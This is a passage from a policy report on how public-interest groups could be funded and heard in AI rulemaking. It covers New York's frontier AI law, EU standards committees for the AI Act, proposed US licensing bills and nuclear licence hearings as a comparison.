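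The procedure can also be slow. When the department last made major changes to its cybersecurity regulation, it circulated a draft in July 2022, formally proposed the changes that November, published a revised proposal in June 2023 and adopted the final text in November 2023. A group that followed such a rulemaking from the first draft and was paid only after adoption would have to cover its own costs for at least 15 months. In an emergency, the department can move much faster by adopting a temporary rule and taking comments while it is in force.

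Some decisions would never go through these steps. Forms, instructions and guidance that only explains the law are not rules under the procedure act. DIGIT can also agree on reporting schedules with individual companies. Large frontier developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models every three months, unless DIGIT accepts a company's request for another reasonable schedule. DWT advises companies to consider asking to report less often. A public-interest group would get no notice of such a request and no opportunity to oppose it.

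### What a commenter could not see

The most useful evidence for a rule about near misses would be what companies have already told the state. But section 1422 of the Act, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), exempts incident reports and quarterly risk summaries from the state's public records law. The public can read companies' frameworks and reports on new models. Companies may redact both to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must normally describe what they removed and why.

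Suppose the developers told DIGIT that a near-miss rule would overwhelm it with thousands of trivial reports. DIGIT could compare that claim with the summaries in its files, but a public-interest group would have to guess whether it was true, even if the group had a well-paid expert. Commenters in an ordinary comment period are not parties and have no right to ask for documents, so there is no equivalent of the protective order that let TURN see AT&T's confidential data.

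From January 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Section 1422 does not require the office to publish that report, so commenters may have no official figures. But the office appears to be free under that section to publish such figures with a proposed rule, which would take little effort and help every commenter.

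DIGIT may also be able to show some reports to an outside specialist, because an exemption from the public records law lets the office refuse requests but does not ban sharing. For the risk summaries, however, the Act requires the office to take reasonable precautions to limit access to authorised personnel. A contractor who signed a confidentiality agreement might qualify, but an independent group's expert probably would not. The Illinois Act is stricter and limits access to personnel with "a specific need to know".

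There are good reasons for the secrecy. The security concerns about EU case files apply here too, and companies might write less candid summaries if their critics could read them. The Act does allow DIGIT to share reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help agencies in other states check what developers tell them, but public-interest groups would still have no access.

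### Whether the charge on developers could pay participants

New York already has a funding source that the EU processes lack. Under section 1428, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the department assesses large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for its operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs of administering the Act's obligations. A developer cannot operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share, and one that misses the deadline still owes the assessment and risks a penalty.

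The Act does not explain how to calculate the shares. Equal shares would be simple, but a developer with $600 million in revenue would then pay as much as one with $60 billion. The department could instead base the shares on revenue or on how much supervision each company needs. When the Legislature allowed it to charge virtual currency businesses for their supervision, the department set out the method in a 2023 regulation. If it did the same here, the public could comment on the method. In Illinois, each developer pays its share of the agency's estimated spending for that year, plus any shortfall from earlier years.

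The text probably allows DIGIT to hire an outside specialist to review frameworks, since that is a cost of administering the companies' obligations. It is much harder to read the text as allowing DIGIT to pay a group that comments on its own proposals. Supporters of such payments could argue that section 1429 authorises rules to implement the Act, that good rules need informed comments, and that paying for those comments is an indirect cost of administration. Developers would answer that the Legislature created a charge to run an office and said nothing about paying advocates.

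The developers' argument looks stronger. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a rule on indoor smoking because health officials had made policy choices that belonged to the Legislature, and making companies pay their critics looks like the same kind of choice. California's utilities commission also relied on implied powers, and faced litigation until the 1984 law. A short amendment to section 1428 naming participants' reasonable costs as an administrative expense would avoid years of uncertainty. The Illinois fee would need a similar change, because it covers the "cost of administration of this Act" and does not mention participants either.

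### Who comments on AI rules

Whether any of this money is necessary depends partly on who would comment without it. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. It later reported more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals writing on their own behalf and about 175 from organisations. Industry and its trade associations submitted roughly 48% of the organisations' comments (about 84), advocacy nonprofits 37% (about 65), and universities and other research bodies 15%.

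Industry was therefore the largest organised group, but it did not dominate the comments. This fits what Tran and colleagues found in comments to federal agencies. However, the federal agency was asking broad questions rather than proposing a rule. Many groups can answer such questions from published work, but fewer could judge whether a particular definition of a near miss would cover the right events, and fewer still could follow a rule through a second round of comments.

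The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making are a closer comparison, because they went through a full state rulemaking, from November 2024 to September 2025. The agency's first draft covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, such as a score that a manager relied on heavily in hiring. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The agency also removed behavioural advertising from this part of the rules.

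These changes brought the rules closer to what business groups had asked for. But the governor and several legislators had also urged the agency to narrow them, and the agency had to consider what its rules would cost. As with the EU code, the direction of the changes does not prove whose arguments succeeded, but it suggests that funding better comments may achieve little when elected officials are the main source of pressure on an agency.

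California's procedure would at least make it easier to judge a claim for compensation. The agency must summarise each objection or recommendation it receives and explain how it changed the rule in response or why it did not, although it may answer repetitive comments together. A group that had defended the original definition could find the agency's reply. The group would not be paid for that defence if compensation depended on the agency adopting its position, since the agency chose the narrower version, but it could still be paid under a test based on useful information.

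### Illinois audits and New York's research centre

Illinois and New York also provide for paid expert scrutiny in other ways. From 2028, Illinois requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency. The duty to have a framework starts at the same time, a year after the duties to register and report incidents.

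An auditor, unlike a commenter, is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor's report describes its methods and any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

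An auditor checks only whether a company has a framework that covers the required subjects and whether the company follows it. If the framework sets a dangerously high threshold for action, the company could follow it faithfully and receive a good report. The auditor can recommend better compliance procedures, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the company accepts too much risk, which is what a public-interest group would want to contest.

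The company also chooses its auditor. Although the fee can't depend on the findings, an auditor that wants the contract again next year may be reluctant to upset its client. The state can't easily check the auditor's work, because the Act guarantees it only a redacted copy of the report. But anyone can read the published version, and an expert working for a public-interest group could use it to question a company's claims. New York commenters could do the same, since the same companies operate in both states.

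New York has put its money into research through the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at the State University of New York's (SUNY's) Binghamton campus, which has $55 million in backing. According to Hoodline's *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton* (2026), $30 million is a donation led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and SUNY is adding $25 million. The $55 million would pay for more than 200 awards of the size that TURN claimed in the merger case.

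SUNY says the centre's purpose is foundational technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported that its researchers will examine, among other things, whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results. Chip Dispatch adds that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks.

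The centre could examine the substance of a framework, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. As part of a state university, it might also count as a government body that DIGIT can share incident reports with, although the Act does not settle this. If the centre does count as one, its researchers could become the best-informed people outside the companies and the regulator.

They would still not represent consumers or the public in a rulemaking. Like the EU's scientific panel, the centre improves what the regulator knows but does not add a third party to the process. It will work alongside DIGIT and depends partly on state money, so it may be reluctant to criticize a weak rule publicly or support a lawsuit against the department. It would be more useful to public-interest groups if it published its reviews of the frameworks during a comment period. A small group could then spend its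 limited funds on arguing about the findings instead of paying for the tests.

### The threat of federal preemption

A federal law or court ruling could end all of this work. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. In a later policy framework, his administration asked for federal law to preempt, or override, state laws, including those on AI development. DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to legislate.

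The three laws differ on deadlines and audits, but they share definitions. They therefore conflict less than the White House suggested when it told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

For a funder, the main risk of preemption is that it could interrupt a rulemaking. If a court suspended the RAISE Act a year into the process, the department might never adopt the rule or publish its final assessment of the comments. A group under a California-style scheme could then go unreimbursed for most of its costs, as TURN did when AT&T abandoned its merger. Paying groups at fixed stages, such as the end of each comment period, would limit the loss. The department would also need to collect the money before the work began, because the charge on developers might disappear along with the Act.

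## Standards committees

The EU already pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses while committees write European standards, including standards for AI. This is the closest thing to intervenor compensation in current AI rule-making. Unlike under California's scheme, the organisations receive grants in advance, and nobody has to find that they contributed anything. They also have no vote. The AI standards now in preparation are for "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, so they affect frontier models only indirectly.

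### How a European AI standard is made

A harmonised standard turns a general duty in EU law into technical instructions. For example, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the risks those systems pose, and a standard describes how to do it. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but most probably will once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, because companies that follow it are then legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

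A joint committee called JTC 21 writes these standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, set it up in June 2021. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief by Sweden's trade board, outlines the early steps, and the European Commission described the later ones in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman:

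| Step | What happens | What a consumer or rights group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission consults interested groups, gets the member states' approval and asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard | Comment on the draft request |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group write the text by consensus | Speak and propose wording, if it has an expert in the group |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it | Comment through a national body |
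| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | Try to persuade a national body |
| Citation | The Commission assesses the standard and decides whether to cite it | Send its criticisms to the Commission |
| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament challenges a cited standard | Ask a government or the Parliament to object |

The national bodies have most of the power. Experts apply to them to join JTC 21, and each body normally has a "mirror committee" that settles the country's position. A rights group that joins a mirror committee can help decide how its country votes, but it may have to pay a membership fee, and companies will probably outnumber its allies there. CEN and CENELEC also hear appeals about how their committees work, but their own governing bodies make the decisions.

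The public enquiry is the easiest step for outsiders to take part in. Anyone in a country whose standards body belongs to CEN or CENELEC can comment without joining that body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In CEN's 2025 report, 31 national bodies (91%) had an online platform for comments.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC weakened this step for AI. Because the standards were late and the high-risk duties were then due to apply in August 2026, they asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active, as an earlier issue of the ETUC newsletter reported. They also allowed publication without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. The committee would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).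 A consumer group could therefore point out a serious mistake and still see companies follow the uncorrected text.

CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and temporary, and said that the full working groups would still see each draft. But the law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned of serious unintended consequences. A timetable presented later in 2025 included meetings to resolve comments within strict time limits, so JTC 21 may still deal with many comments before publication.

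CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Adoption alone doesn't give companies the presumption of compliance, because the Commission must also assess and cite the standard. As of February 2026, it had cited no standards for the AI Act.

### What the EU pays for

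The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) lets the EU fund organisations that represent four kinds of interest in standardisation. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives their average yearly grants and describes what they do in JTC 21:

| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
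| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year. They cover work on all European standards, from toys to medical devices, so AI gets only part of the money. The largest grant goes to SBS, whose members have a commercial stake in the standards. Small firms may well need help against large ones, but SBS would not count as a public-interest participant under a scheme that excluded commercial interests.

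The regulation requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage and facilitate the funded groups' participation, from the first proposal for a standard to its later revision. The groups can join the technical discussions, propose wording and, as SBS shows, even lead a working group. The Commission also consults them before it requests a standard. But they cannot vote. A 2022 amendment reserved the decision to adopt a requested standard for the national bodies, so giving the groups a vote would probably require new legislation.

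A newcomer would find it hard to qualify for this money. The consumer organisation, for example, must be independent of industry and have a mandate from national consumer organisations in at least two-thirds of the member states. Meeting these requirements is good evidence that it speaks for consumers. The requirements also make the organisation difficult to replace, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the seat.

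None of the four categories is for organisations that work mainly on fundamental rights. This mattered less when harmonised standards dealt with things like the flammability of toys. Academics cited in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, say the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Groups such as 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, take part in JTC 21 without belonging to the four funded categories. The Commission has also paid for specific activities to help civil society and small businesses participate.

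The groups must report on what they do with the money, but ANEC doesn't have to show that a committee adopted its wording. This is practical, since the Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported, and few small groups could wait that long to recover their costs. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the €4.2 million a year has changed.

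### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count them. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, added others whom members' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. It then classified them by the kind of organisation they represented.

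It identified 143 people on the committee. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The other 29 (20%) were in none of these groups. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

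The Commission told the investigators that more than 200 experts took part, so the count probably missed over a quarter of them. The count also relied on self-reported memberships, not all of which the investigators could confirm. The investigators seem too confident in seeing no reason to expect a bias, because consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work. The count also doesn't measure how active each person was, and outsiders don't know which clients the consultants were working for.

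A questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025 produced a different result. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since a self-employed consultant, for example, could be an "independent" in the questionnaire and a consultant in the count. But the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how the task group classified them. In January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry still provided most of the participants.

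The national committees probably matter more, because they decide the votes. More than half the members of France's AI committee came from industry, and 4% came from civil society. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, and industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. An anonymous expert said that people from seven countries who made very similar points in one meeting all had the same line manager.

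### Time, cost and influence

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people who worked on European AI standards. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that taking part in meetings and consolidating all the feedback was a full-time job. An expert from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to documents. Experts usually paid for their own travel and hotels. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards.

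The campaigners interviewed few people and chose whom to speak to. But JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, however hard the non-profits try. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the regulation found that EU money covered most of the four funded groups' costs. Both accounts can be true, since most other non-profits don't receive these grants, and even a group that can cover its costs may have only one person to send.

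Civil society participants told the investigators they were making a difference in the working groups, where members settle the text by consensus. Their clearest success is a procedural one, the task group on inclusiveness, which SBS and ETUC proposed and JTC 21 created in January 2023. The task group has since published a newsletter, run the membership questionnaire and proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive.

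Wording that a funded group changed is much harder to find in AI standards. The best-documented dispute was about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. According to an expert on JTC 21, large US technology companies pushed the committee to use it for the AI Act's quality management duty. Critics objected that the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under such a definition, a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits. After more than a year's delay, JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission separately concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the quality management duty.

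SBS leads the working group responsible for quality management, but the investigation does not attribute this result to SBS or any other funded group. If one of them did persuade the committee, it would have trouble proving it, because the committee's working documents may not be shared outside the organisations that cooperate with CEN and CENELEC, and participants need consent to identify anyone else who made a remark that is not in the official minutes.

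CEN and CENELEC committees normally record each enquiry comment in a table, with the change it proposes and the committee's response. But the tables are internal, and outsiders' comments usually arrive under a national body's name. If CEN and CENELEC published the tables with each commenter's name, a funder could see which suggestions the committee had accepted.

### How far the standards reach frontier models

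The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act, which deal with matters such as data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight for high-risk systems. It doesn't cover the articles on general-purpose models. A consumer group's work in JTC 21 today, however successful, would therefore not change what OpenAI or Anthropic must do about cyberattacks or loss of control.

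The standards can still affect these companies indirectly. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model has to show that the tool is accurate and secure, so it may demand test results from the model's developer. A developer that sells its own high-risk system would have the same duties as any other provider.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have requested any of the standards for general-purpose models that could eventually replace the code of practice. JTC 21 also had little room to start work on them without a request. In September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the existing request until JTC 21 had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

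The best time for public-interest groups to act would be while a future standards request is being written. The current request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small businesses and societal groups to participate. A request for frontier model standards could also require them to publish their responses to comments or reserve places for specialists in AI safety and fundamental rights. Once drafting of the standards has begun, a group would have to persuade the committee to agree to these terms.

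### ISO, IEC and NIST

ISO/IEC SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards, matters in Europe because JTC 21 borrows from it. A 2024 CEN and CENELEC chart showed that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO and IEC ones. Corporate representatives had edited six of the seven international standards for which the chart named an editor.

Countries take part in SC 42 through their national standards bodies. Each participating country has one vote, and only national bodies can appeal. A consumer group can join its national committee, often for a fee. An international organisation can instead apply for liaison status, which lets it comment and nominate experts but not vote. The groups the EU funds have no automatic right to attend. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said these groups would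 need to double their resources to attend.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that mostly publishes voluntary guidance. It wrote its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework with the help of workshops and written comments that were open to anyone without a fee. It has also asked the public to comment on early "zero drafts", which it then offers to private standards organisations. Taking part in NIST's work is therefore cheaper than taking part in SC 42, but commenters cannot vote or appeal decisions, and companies can ignore the guidance. Groups that want to influence the US position in SC 42 have to work through INCITS, a private organisation that charges its members annual fees.

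International and American standards may currently affect frontier developers more directly than JTC 21's do. California's frontier AI law requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A company could meet that duty with a weak standard, so the content of the standards matters even though no agency enforces them. The EU's grants don't pay American groups to work on these standards, and there seems to be no similar American programme.

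### Should committees settle questions of value?

Supporters of standards committees argue that technical rules need the knowledge of people who build the technology, and that consensus produces standards companies will accept. Kommerskollegium describes the European process as open and inclusive because small businesses, consumers and social groups take part in the drafting alongside the national delegations. The Commission adds that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups because they would exclude AI providers, whose expertise JTC 21 needs.

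The Commission also checks the committee's work, which helps guard against a standard that falls short of the law. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

These arguments are convincing for technical questions, such as how to measure a system's error rate. They are weaker when the law leaves a value choice open. For example, the AI Act requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much bias against minority job applicants would be acceptable. Knowing how to build a hiring tool doesn't give anyone special authority to decide that. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that fails to meet the Act's requirements, but says it otherwise has no power to interfere with the technical content. Where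 the Act is vague, a committee's choice could therefore stand as one of several reasonable readings.

Legislators could reduce this problem by making more of the value choices themselves. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed that a Commission review board check that new product laws don't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Grants are a weaker remedy. They help a group explain why a threshold is too lax, but the national delegations still vote on it.

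Taking part through national bodies is also difficult, even when the membership fee is affordable, because following several standards for years takes staff. Only a large organisation can do this in many countries at once. The EU's grants partly make up for this at the European level, but they don't give a consumer group a seat in each national committee. The funded groups told the Commission's evaluators that fragmented national participation reduced their impact.

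Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaints about secrecy and industry dominance to the European Ombudsman. In April 2026 the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted that the EU's Court of Justice had required public access to approved harmonised standards, but had not decided whether agendas, minutes and lists of participants must also be public. The Commission believes they need not be, because disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

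*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that the Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She found that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to increase civil society's participation, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how to do so. The finding of no maladministration does not settle whether the committees are a fair place to decide how much bias is acceptable.

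### The proposed reform

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to EUbusiness, it would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by civil society, small businesses and academics. It would also add transparency requirements and provide free access to harmonised standards. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

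KAN (2025), a German body that works on occupational safety standards, reports that while preparing the proposal, the Commission considered stronger voting rights for societal groups and a minimum level of participation in committees that the EU helps fund. The EUbusiness summary of the proposal doesn't mention voting rights. Stronger national duties could still help, because groups need better access to the delegations that vote.

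The funded groups also want reliable money. ANEC's *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation* calls for stable funding from the EU and the European Free Trade Association countries. At a March 2026 hearing, the small-business association SMEunited asked for dedicated funding in the EU's long-term budget (EESC, 2026). In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three business groups asked for stronger representation of small firms.

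The Commission also wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. This could make participation cheaper, since a public-interest group would follow each standard for less time. But if the committees save that time by shortening comment periods or relying on small drafting groups, as JTC 21 did in 2025, a public-interest group with one specialist would find it harder to keep up. *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published by CEN-CENELEC, warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness.

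## Licensing proposals and the hearings they would need

If AI developers needed a licence to release a frontier model, a regulator would have to judge beforehand whether the model was safe enough, and a public-interest group could argue that it wasn't. Such a proceeding would be the closest AI equivalent of a utility rate case. Large frontier developers register in New York by filing a disclosure statement, which doesn't involve a judgement about whether a model is safe enough to release.

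Members of Congress have proposed several licensing systems, and Congress has enacted none of them. The proposals cover at length who tests a model and who can block it, but they offer outsiders much less. The main House bill gives a hearing only to the developer. Nuclear law shows how a broader hearing right works, but a nuclear hearing can last longer than an AI model stays current, so Congress could not simply copy the nuclear process.

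### Who would decide, and on what evidence

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an independent federal body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Developers would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The senators also wanted private individuals to be able to sue, but did not describe how anyone could object to a licence. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have required advanced models to go through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment.

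The closest successor is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which appeared in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, and says it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the bill would be a natural place to require public notice and written reasons for decisions that officials now make informally.

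**Licensed private regulators.** Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in a 2023 paper of that name. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, license private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. Companies would have an incentive to pick the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on how well the government supervises the regulators.

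California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, included part of this idea. State-approved private organisations would have certified developers, who would then have gained some protection in lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so developers would not have needed it to release a model, as they would a licence. The bill stalled in the state Senate in 2025 and does not appear to have become law.

The FRONTIER Act is the federal version and the main rival to the other bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before two House committees, with Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have an Under Secretary of Commerce license "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at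 least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risk.

The bill licenses verifiers, and developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model. It defines adequate control as enough control for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. People who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and the bill leaves that judgement to a verifier that the developer chooses and pays. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers because Congress would otherwise have to write technical standards into a law that would soon be out of date. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomed the prospect of a competitive market. Some in industry disliked even the June discussion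 draft, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three other House members, would do the same.

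**A ban and a new department.** In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new department had rules and a review process. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that after the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The bill would therefore become a licensing system once the pause ended. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

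Under a ban, a model that met the definition would be prohibited regardless of its benefits, so a group could usefully argue only about whether the model met the definition. A board of AI experts would advise the department, but the sponsors' summary does not mention hearings.

**A court order.** Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only in an emergency. According to figures in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose an imminent risk of casualties or damage above the thresholds in the state laws. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators.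 The evaluators would not need a licence.

This is narrower than the policy Anthropic announced in June, which would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who called the draft a translation of that policy for a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the text after safety advocates criticized it.

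### What outsiders would get

| Decision | Who makes it | What the company can do | What an outside group can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act rules on safety frameworks and verifiers | Under Secretary of Commerce | Comment on the draft | Comment on the draft |
| FRONTIER Act licence for a verifier | Under Secretary, with advice from expert panels | The verifier submits its plan | Nothing the bill guarantees |
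| FRONTIER Act assessment of a developer | The verifier | Answer the findings and describe its corrections | Read a redacted report within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order against a model | Secretary of Commerce | Have a hearing, see the evidence and go to court | Read a final order after the Secretary publishes it |
| Sanders-Casar approval | New department | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary |
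| Court order under Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Defend itself as a party | Ask to intervene or to file a brief |

The emergency order in the July FRONTIER text is the closest of these to a contested case about a model's safety. After the Secretary issues a provisional order, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show the developer all the information behind the order. But the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions, so a public-interest group might not learn about a provisional order until the hearing is over.

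A group would have even less recourse if the Secretary decided not to act. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. The bill also lets only the developer ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Public-interest groups would have more opportunity to take part in the rulemaking. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers, and any group could comment. A group could ask for public notice of each verifier's application and a chance to object, since the bill lets the Under Secretary adopt any other rules the licensing system reasonably needs. Objecting to applications may be their best opportunity under the bill, because a weak verifier could affect every assessment it later carries out. But the bill's fee on large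 developers covers only the cost of running the register of disclosure statements, so it could not be used to pay a group for this work.

Public-interest groups have not made participation a priority. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for state laws, but not for hearings or money to take part in them. Senators were then debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month.

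### How a nuclear licence hearing works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build or run a reactor. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to grant a hearing at the request of any person "whose interest may be affected" and to admit that person as a party. This right is much harder to use in practice than the Act's wording suggests.

Under the NRC's long-standing rules, a challenger normally has 60 days after the public notice to file a petition. The petition must show that the licence could harm the challenger, which is easiest for people who live nearby. In cases about new power reactors, the NRC has generally presumed this for anyone within 50 miles. The petition must also contain at least one acceptable "contention", a specific claim that something in the application is wrong or missing. The challenger has to:

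- state the issue precisely and explain the basis for it
- show that it falls within the scope of the case and matters to a finding the NRC must make
- support it with facts or expert opinion
- point to the part of the application in dispute, or to what the application leaves out.

A general argument that nuclear power is dangerous would fail. An argument that the NRC's safety standard is too lax would also fail, because a challenger normally has to contest the regulations themselves in a rulemaking, not in a licensing case.

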